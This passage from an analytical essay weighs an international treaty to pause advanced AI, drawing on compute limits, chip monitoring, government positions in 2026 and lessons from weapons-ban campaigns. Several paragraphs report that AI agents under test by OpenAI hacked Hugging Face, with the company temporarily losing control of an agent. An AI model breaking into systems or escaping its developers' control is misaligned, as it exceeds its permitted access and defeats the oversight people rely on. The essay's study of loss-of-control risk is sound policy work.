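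| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

These limits would have prohibited training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit. The pause letter would have allowed companies to keep training models up to GPT-4's level. MIRI's treaty would not, though people could keep using existing models.

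Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. They chose low limits because they think a limit that is too high could be fatal, and they would let governments revise the numbers later.

To enforce the limits, members would have to find the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower limit in about a week and reach the upper limit in roughly two years. The rule on chips would make prohibited training slow and awkward to hide, but a small group could still do training that needs approval without asking for it.

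The most contentious part of the draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Better methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unrestricted training run could produce a model as capable as a run at the upper limit can today. Without the ban, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think they are unavoidable here. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so intelligence agencies could keep track of them through interviews and whistleblowers.

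The United States and China would lead the treaty and start as the only members of its governing council. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. They expect most other governments to follow the two powers. Members would impose sanctions on those that refused. If sanctions failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project, which presumably includes sabotage or force.

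Their reasoning also suggests that the plan would work only for a limited time. It regulates training because they wanted to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous system. Once AI can do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use existing models, which requires more intrusive inspection. They wrote the draft in 2025, when that problem seemed further away. By June 2026 Anthropic was warning about AI that improves itself, and wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

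### What the public thinks

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of Americans with its October 2025 statement. The poll found that 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because the 95 per cent also includes anyone who wants light regulation or has no opinion.

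The 64 per cent figure is more useful, but the question is about building a machine before anyone knows it is safe, which few people would say they want. The figure also doesn't show how people would respond to the counter-argument that China might build it first. Americans dropped much of their opposition to autonomous drones after reading that the drones made fewer mistakes, and much of their support for the nuclear ban after reading that its verification was weak.

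Some critics of the 2023 appeals objected that talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing, such as biased decisions and disinformation. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harm. People worried much more about immediate harm than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

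This is good evidence that the distraction argument is wrong about ordinary readers. It is weaker evidence about ministers and foundations, who have limited time and money and may well neglect one problem when they take up another. It also gives campaigners a reason to consider which danger to put first. The red lines appeal, which combines child safety and disinformation with loss of control, is closer to what most people worry about than the 2023 statement was.

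### Where governments stood in late 2026

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. On Monday the 21st, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The same day, the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which had first met in July, warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Tuesday the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. This account comes from the Future of Life Institute (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*), which welcomed the speeches but complained that they lacked practical measures.

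The United States opposed all of this. Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). His administration has preferred voluntary measures at home, including a June executive order that let the government test frontier models early if companies agreed.

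Yet Trump has agreed to limited arrangements with China. Four days after his speech, at the end of a summit in Washington, he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The White House added that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not go into what it meant.

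The most specific result concerned weapons. On 20 November, as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were collapsing into a compromise, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later in the same interview said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version covers much less, because a drone picking its own target is unlikely to count as a major operation. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

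China has sounded more interested in international rules. In Shenzhen, Xi urged China and the United States to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, so a Chinese official who wants a treaty can now cite a party journal. But China has called for a nuclear ban without supporting the ban treaty, so its statements are a poor guide to what it would sign. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, which gave China little reason to trust a treaty based on counting chips.

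The European Union's AI Act bans a list of uses that it considers an unacceptable risk, which makes it the largest working example of red lines. President Emmanuel Macron of France was among the leaders who asked for stronger controls at the UN. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and had named AI safety as a priority. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires members to use AI in ways that respect human rights and democracy, but it does not limit how powerful a model may be.

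The UN's own institutions for governing AI are still weak. Governments created the scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance through a 2024 agreement. Chesterman, who had worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. He thinks major institutions usually grow out of a crisis, as the League of Nations grew out of the First World War.

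### The case against a treaty

Many researchers think the danger is too speculative to justify a treaty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and that people will have time to adapt. Scher and colleagues reply that a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and point out that the nuclear industry guards against much smaller risks. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by studying how its parts fail, whereas the 10 per cent figure comes from asking people for their opinion. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at the main AI conferences, 38 per cent, an alarming share but still a minority, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI outperforms humans at every task.

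The Hugging Face incident makes it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical. It showed that a company could temporarily lose control of an agent, which is far from human extinction. It is therefore stronger evidence for a rule about AI agents that break into computer systems than for a halt lasting decades.

Other critics fear the treaty more than the technology, because governments that track every large group of chips and monitor researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a fair point about the companies, but it is less reassuring about a treaty run at first by two governments, one of which is already authoritarian.

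Critics of the October 2025 statement objected that nobody knew how to enforce a prohibition safely. The newsletter *AI 140* mocked them for preferring to build superintelligence without knowing how to do that safely either. This is a good answer to people who want to build it regardless, but it does not help a government decide whom to trust with the inspections.

Even a successful halt would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Campaigners say that specialised tools can provide the cures and scientific discoveries people want, and MIRI's draft makes exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. But much of what people find useful today comes from general-purpose models. If better ones would speed up medical research, a halt of several decades would lead to deaths that faster research could have prevented, and supporters have to argue that the danger is large enough to justify this.

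Some people accept the danger but prefer national rules to a treaty. The American research organisation RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how AI will develop (summarised in Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 473*). National rules are quicker to pass and easier to correct. But competition weakens them, because each government fears that its own companies will fall behind. Some employees of these companies share this worry. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people at leading Western laboratories have asked the American government to help them pace AI progress.

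Countries may not have to choose between national rules and a treaty. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked every country to license AI systems, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, stop work on AI that improves itself, and ban companies that break basic safety rules from its market. Any government could pass such laws without waiting for a treaty, and the market bans would put pressure on foreign companies too. The Sanders–Casar bill combines an American ban with an instruction to seek agreements with other countries.

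## What the weapons cases imply for an AI treaty

The table compares the seven weapons campaigns on the features that might explain their results. "Holders" are the states that had the weapon or were developing it.

| Weapon and result | Name | Visible victims | Clear category | Value to holders | Leading states | Decision rule | Did the main holders accept a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
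| Blinding lasers: ban, 1995 | Plain | None yet | Yes | Low or unproven | Sweden, Switzerland | Consensus | Yes |
| Landmines: ban, 1997 | Ordinary | Many | Yes | Moderate | Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium | No veto | Some |
| Cluster munitions: ban, 2008 | Technical | Many | Yes, with exceptions | Moderate to high | Norway and six others | No veto | Some |
| Napalm: limits on use, 1980 | Notorious | Many | Partly | Considerable | Sweden | Consensus | No |
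| Depleted uranium: no treaty | Alarming | Disputed | Yes | High | None | No negotiations | No |
| Nuclear weapons: ban, 2017 | Notorious | Many | Yes | Very high | Austria, Mexico, Norway at first | No veto | No |
| Autonomous weapons: no treaty | Vivid | Hardly any confirmed | No | High and rising | Austria, Mexico and others | Consensus | No |

Vivid names did not reliably lead to bans. No treaty bans napalm or "killer robots", two of the most vivid names, while governments banned landmines and cluster munitions under their ordinary names. Visible victims also explain little, since blinding lasers were banned without any and napalm was not banned despite a great many. All four bans cover a weapon that officers can tell apart from the things they want to keep. Depleted uranium also meets that condition but is not banned, so a clear category is not enough to secure a ban.

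A weapon's military value is the best guide to whether the states that hold it will join a ban. Those states readily gave up blinding lasers, some gave up mines and cluster munitions, and none gave up nuclear weapons. The decision rule is a better guide to whether a ban is adopted at all. All three negotiations without a veto produced one, while the forum that required consensus banned only blinding lasers, the weapon armies wanted least.

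However, supporters partly choose the rule by choosing the forum. The landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left the CCW after a single failed attempt, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*. Supporters are more likely to leave when they expect a worthwhile treaty elsewhere, so a weapon's value may also influence which forum they choose.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) studied many more cases, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the cluster munition treaty. They counted a measure as successful only if it restrained what states did. They too found that military value mattered most. Agreements also did better when the rule was simple, when states could see whether others were obeying it, and when few states had to agree.

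States sometimes forgo weapons that have military value. The threat of gas alone makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim, yet most states have refrained from using chemical weapons. Petrova likewise rejects the view that governments ban only useless weapons, and Britain's decision to give up cluster munitions it had recently used supports her argument.

Seven cases cannot show which feature mattered most. The features tend to occur together, because when armies can do without a weapon, states are more likely to lead a campaign against it and some of its holders are more likely to break with the others and support the campaign. The table omits weapons that never had a campaign, and campaigners probably avoided many of those because they expected to lose. The cases also influenced one another, since many of the same people worked on several of them.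 Anyone who rates a weapon's military value today already knows whether armies gave it up, which may bias the rating.

### How advanced AI compares

Advanced AI causes no distinctive injury, so campaigners would have no evidence as plain as a mine victim's missing leg. If AI helped someone make a virus or shut down a power grid, the victims would suffer a disease or a blackout. Neither would look like the work of AI, though investigators might eventually trace the cause.

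AI is also poorly suited to a simple rule. Scharre and Lamberth write that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", and compare it to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They think governments could still ban particular military uses. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that proposals for AI arms control often take this narrower approach, partly because software is hard to inspect. But banning particular uses does not stop anyone from building a more capable system, which is what the people most worried about superintelligence want to prevent.

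Most uses of AI are civilian. This need not rule out a treaty, because inspectors already check the chemical industry for weapons production. But a laboratory can identify a nerve agent, while the same AI model can help both a hospital and a hacker. A limit on training would therefore require governments to give up much more than the laser ban did, which let armies keep their rangefinders. Chesterman adds that much of the economy now depends on AI companies' success. Finance ministers, who had little reason to care about landmines, would oppose a treaty that threatened those companies.

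A treaty is easier because a few AI companies in a few countries make the decisions that matter most. The supply of chips is just as concentrated. A small number of factories make virtually all the most powerful AI chips, using memory and machinery from a handful of suppliers (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Armed groups cannot make these chips, though they can make landmines in a workshop.

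This advantage applies mainly to training. By Barnett's figures, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so inspectors would have to monitor far more places if a treaty's controls began only after a dangerous model existed.

### One country outside the treaty

The landmine treaty does some good in any country that carries it out. When Croatia clears a minefield, Croatian farmers are safer whatever Russia does. Some AI rules would work the same way. A ban on chatbots that manipulate children, for example, would protect children in any country that enforced it.

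A treaty against losing control of AI would not protect its members from an accident in a country that stayed out, however many countries joined, because a system built in one country could do damage everywhere. If Austria, Mexico and New Zealand promised never to build superintelligence, they would give up something they were not close to building and would be no safer from an American or Chinese accident.

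A partial treaty could still delay rivals if it included the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets about 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing what the leader has discovered. If the leader stops, there is less and less to absorb, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. Gan chose illustrative inputs, so the twelve months are not a forecast. But the reasoning suggests that people who expect rivals to overtake a paused leader almost at once may be too pessimistic.

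Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what members of a hypothetical treaty among the NATO countries and China should do if an outsider catches up by acquiring enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. Developers have built a large data centre in as little as four months, so he recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. Most of the 86 agreements he uses for comparison have longer notice periods. A short notice period makes joining safer but also makes the treaty easier to abandon during a scare.

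Finke also suggests that members of an AI treaty might cite an outsider's progress as a "fundamental change of circumstances", the argument Ukraine used to suspend the landmine ban. The argument would probably be just as weak for AI, since the treaty's negotiators would have considered the possibility of outsiders making progress.

The alternative is to stop outsiders from catching up. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips and the means of making them to every country that stayed out. It cites the blinding laser protocol as a precedent for banning a new technology early, but its treatment of outsiders is closer to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth recall predictions of 25 to 30 nuclear powers within a few decades, but there are only nine. They attribute much of the difference to how hard the bomb is to build. By contrast, they say, an export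 agreement on missiles and drones has struggled because drones became easy to make.

Advanced chips are currently more like bombs than drones in this respect. But the better training methods become, the fewer chips an outsider needs.

### Before the harm or after it

In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described a dilemma that Chesterman applies to AI. Acting early is easier but relies on guesswork, while waiting gives governments better information but makes it harder to act.

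Early weapons bans have a mixed record. The bans on exploding bullets (1868) and blinding lasers largely held. But the 1899 Hague conference's ban on dropping bombs from balloons soon lapsed, and its gas ban applied to shells but not to the canisters Germany used to release gas in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early bans work better when they describe what a weapon is intended to do, because technical details change.

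That advice is hard to apply to advanced AI. A manufacturer of blinding lasers intends to blind people, but no company intends to lose control of its model, so a rule based on intent would permit the accident campaigners fear. Drafters therefore turn to limits on the computing power used in training. But better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a given model by a factor of at least three each year, and Barnett cites an estimate as high as sixty. At that higher rate, after two years a fixed limit would allow a model that would take 3,600 times the limit to train with today's methods. An AI treaty would need a quick way to revise its limits, which the weapons bans did not need.

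A disaster would make governments more willing to act. Besides the League of Nations, Chesterman cites the nuclear inspectorate, which followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the modern taboo on chemical weapons, which owed much to the trenches of the First World War. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* makes a similar point about the 1940s, when governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. It also warns that a future technology may not cause visible harm before governments have to regulate it.

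Governments acted slowly even after Hiroshima. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency twelve years later, in 1957, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970, when five countries already had the bomb. But governments sometimes move quickly without a war, as they did in the 1980s to protect the ozone layer.

A delay like that could be worse with AI because models are easy to copy. Barnett notes that the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, and his ratings of which mistakes would be irreversible are his own judgement, but the problem of copies exists whether or not one supports a halt.

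He recommends measures that keep the option of a halt open but require fairly little now. This seems the best answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because governments would not need to agree yet on how dangerous AI is. The campaign against cluster munitions was similar, in that charities had formed their coalition three years before the 2006 war in Lebanon and so were ready when governments became interested.

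### Agreements the holders make with each other

The other model is an agreement among the countries that have the technology, with inspections to enforce it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. It finds only two major non-nuclear agreements with such requirements since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

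*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines how several security agreements worked and how members broke them. The table gives four of its cases.

| Agreement | How members check one another | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons | Inspections, satellites and data exchange | Russia stopped inspections and suspended its participation in 2023 |
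| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | International inspectors, who can report a country to the UN Security Council | Iran had a secret programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspectors, who can visit any member | Syria used chemical weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme until defectors exposed it |

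Inspections do not catch everything, but Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, based mainly on the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with the convention, partly to protect companies' trade secrets, and AI companies would surely raise the same objection.

These agreements also give powerful states a formal role in decisions, whereas the landmine process let governments that opposed a ban only observe. The nuclear agency reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia settled disputes by consensus, so each had a veto. That worked for years because both wanted the treaty, which suggests that the veto in the CCW is harmful mainly when a member does not want a result.

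Complicated rules are also more practical when a treaty has few members. In the cases Scharre and Lamberth studied, rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances usually collapsed in wartime, as those on submarines and bombing did. The detailed American–Soviet limits were an exception. Only two countries had to agree, and the limits applied to what each built in peacetime, as a cap on AI training would.

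In Gan's model of such an agreement, both countries pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that cheats later can therefore overtake the other sooner, and the other has less time to notice and respond. The follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months at the start to less than six after two years. Detecting cheating faster requires more monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits. The table shows when that happens in his example.

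| Assumption | How long the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not worth starting |

Gan compares this with a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year pause. None of the periods in the table comes close to five years, but the figures are less precise than they look because they depend on his assumptions about what each government gains and what monitoring costs. His more useful result is that growing stocks of chips make a pause harder to police. Negotiators who want a long pause should therefore limit new chips as well as training.

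Nobody yet knows whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites only one study, which shows that a facility with the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can be detected. At the speed assumed earlier for MIRI's draft, such a facility would pass the draft's upper limit on training in little more than a day. Inspectors might be able to find smaller sites too, but the paper does not establish how small, nor how the United States and China would check each other or respond to a violation.

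Some critics reject AI arms control altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to make a state much more powerful, which is why the United States and China invest so heavily in it. Military value does count against a treaty in the weapons cases. But a powerful technology also gives each country more reason to want limits on its rival, and Cold War governments sometimes accepted limits on themselves in exchange. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) supports arms control but reports another objection, that an agreement can make war more likely if it upsets a balance of power that had kept the peace.

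The nuclear agreements are also a less encouraging model than they were. In *No Losers*, Perkovich writes that the system of nuclear arms control that helped end the Cold War may be beyond repair. He blames new technologies, contests among more than two powers, and domestic politics that punish compromise, all of which an AI agreement would also face.

### What campaigning could add

Campaigners can have the most influence on domestic politics. A president who limits American AI will face accusations of surrendering to China, and visible public support would make those accusations less damaging. In Gan's model, racing and cooperating are both stable, and neither country wants to stop alone, so each needs some reason to believe that the other will stop too. Scientists and campaigners who talk to both governments could help provide that reason, though the model does not test this.

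Civil society groups could also help detect cheating. Defectors and an opposition group exposed the Soviet and Iranian programmes, so an AI treaty should protect employees who report secret training. The landmine campaign has monitored compliance with its treaty for decades, but its researchers can visit minefields and hospitals. A data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing, so civil society groups monitoring an AI treaty would depend on insiders.

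A third contribution would be to recruit countries that supply the chip industry. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. These countries are "critical" states in Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, although none leads in building AI models. The middle-sized states behind the landmine ban had no comparable leverage over the American or Russian armies. But the United States could put heavy pressure on the chip suppliers, which would also lose valuable sales.

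Stigma would be poorly suited to a temporary halt. The landmine campaign taught people that the weapon was unacceptable in all circumstances, and its treaty has no end date. Many people who want to pause AI would allow development to resume once it is safe. Finke looked at eight earlier agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. A campaign that had persuaded the public that superintelligence was simply evil would find it hard to support relaxing them later.

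### Could stigma work on a small industry?

Some campaigners would reply that they do not need the United States and China to sign anything. If a few companies make the important decisions, then employees, customers and allied governments could pressure them directly. Belfield points out that governments rely on AI researchers both to advise on autonomous weapons and to build them, which gives researchers influence that landmine victims never had.

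Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether states obey it. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Petrova argues that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions restrained the United States, which changed its policies on both weapons without joining either treaty. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply with even a formal AI agreement if members cannot switch off each other's chips.

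Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of the restraint in war to fear of retaliation. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried one. Syria's government used gas on its own people, who could not retaliate with gas. A company that breaks an informal promise about AI faces bad publicity, but its rivals may respond by speeding up their own development, which harms everyone.

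The corporate examples are also weaker precedents than they look. KAIST could renounce autonomous weapons without giving up its main activity, and companies that stopped making landmines could still sell other weapons. Leading AI companies would have to slow the work their value depends on, and none did so when the 2023 letter asked for a pause. According to Chesterman, technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

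Pressure would also be uneven. Employees in San Francisco and London can resign or write open letters more safely than those in Beijing. If the most careful researchers left a company, their replacements might worry less about safety. American allies who wanted to influence US policy on cluster munitions ended up negotiating a clause that let them keep fighting alongside US forces.

Stigma is therefore more likely to stop a practice that a company can give up without losing much money, such as selling a system that helps people make biological weapons. The campaigners' view would have much stronger evidence if a leading company gave up a profitable line of research under public pressure and stayed out of it while its competitors continued.
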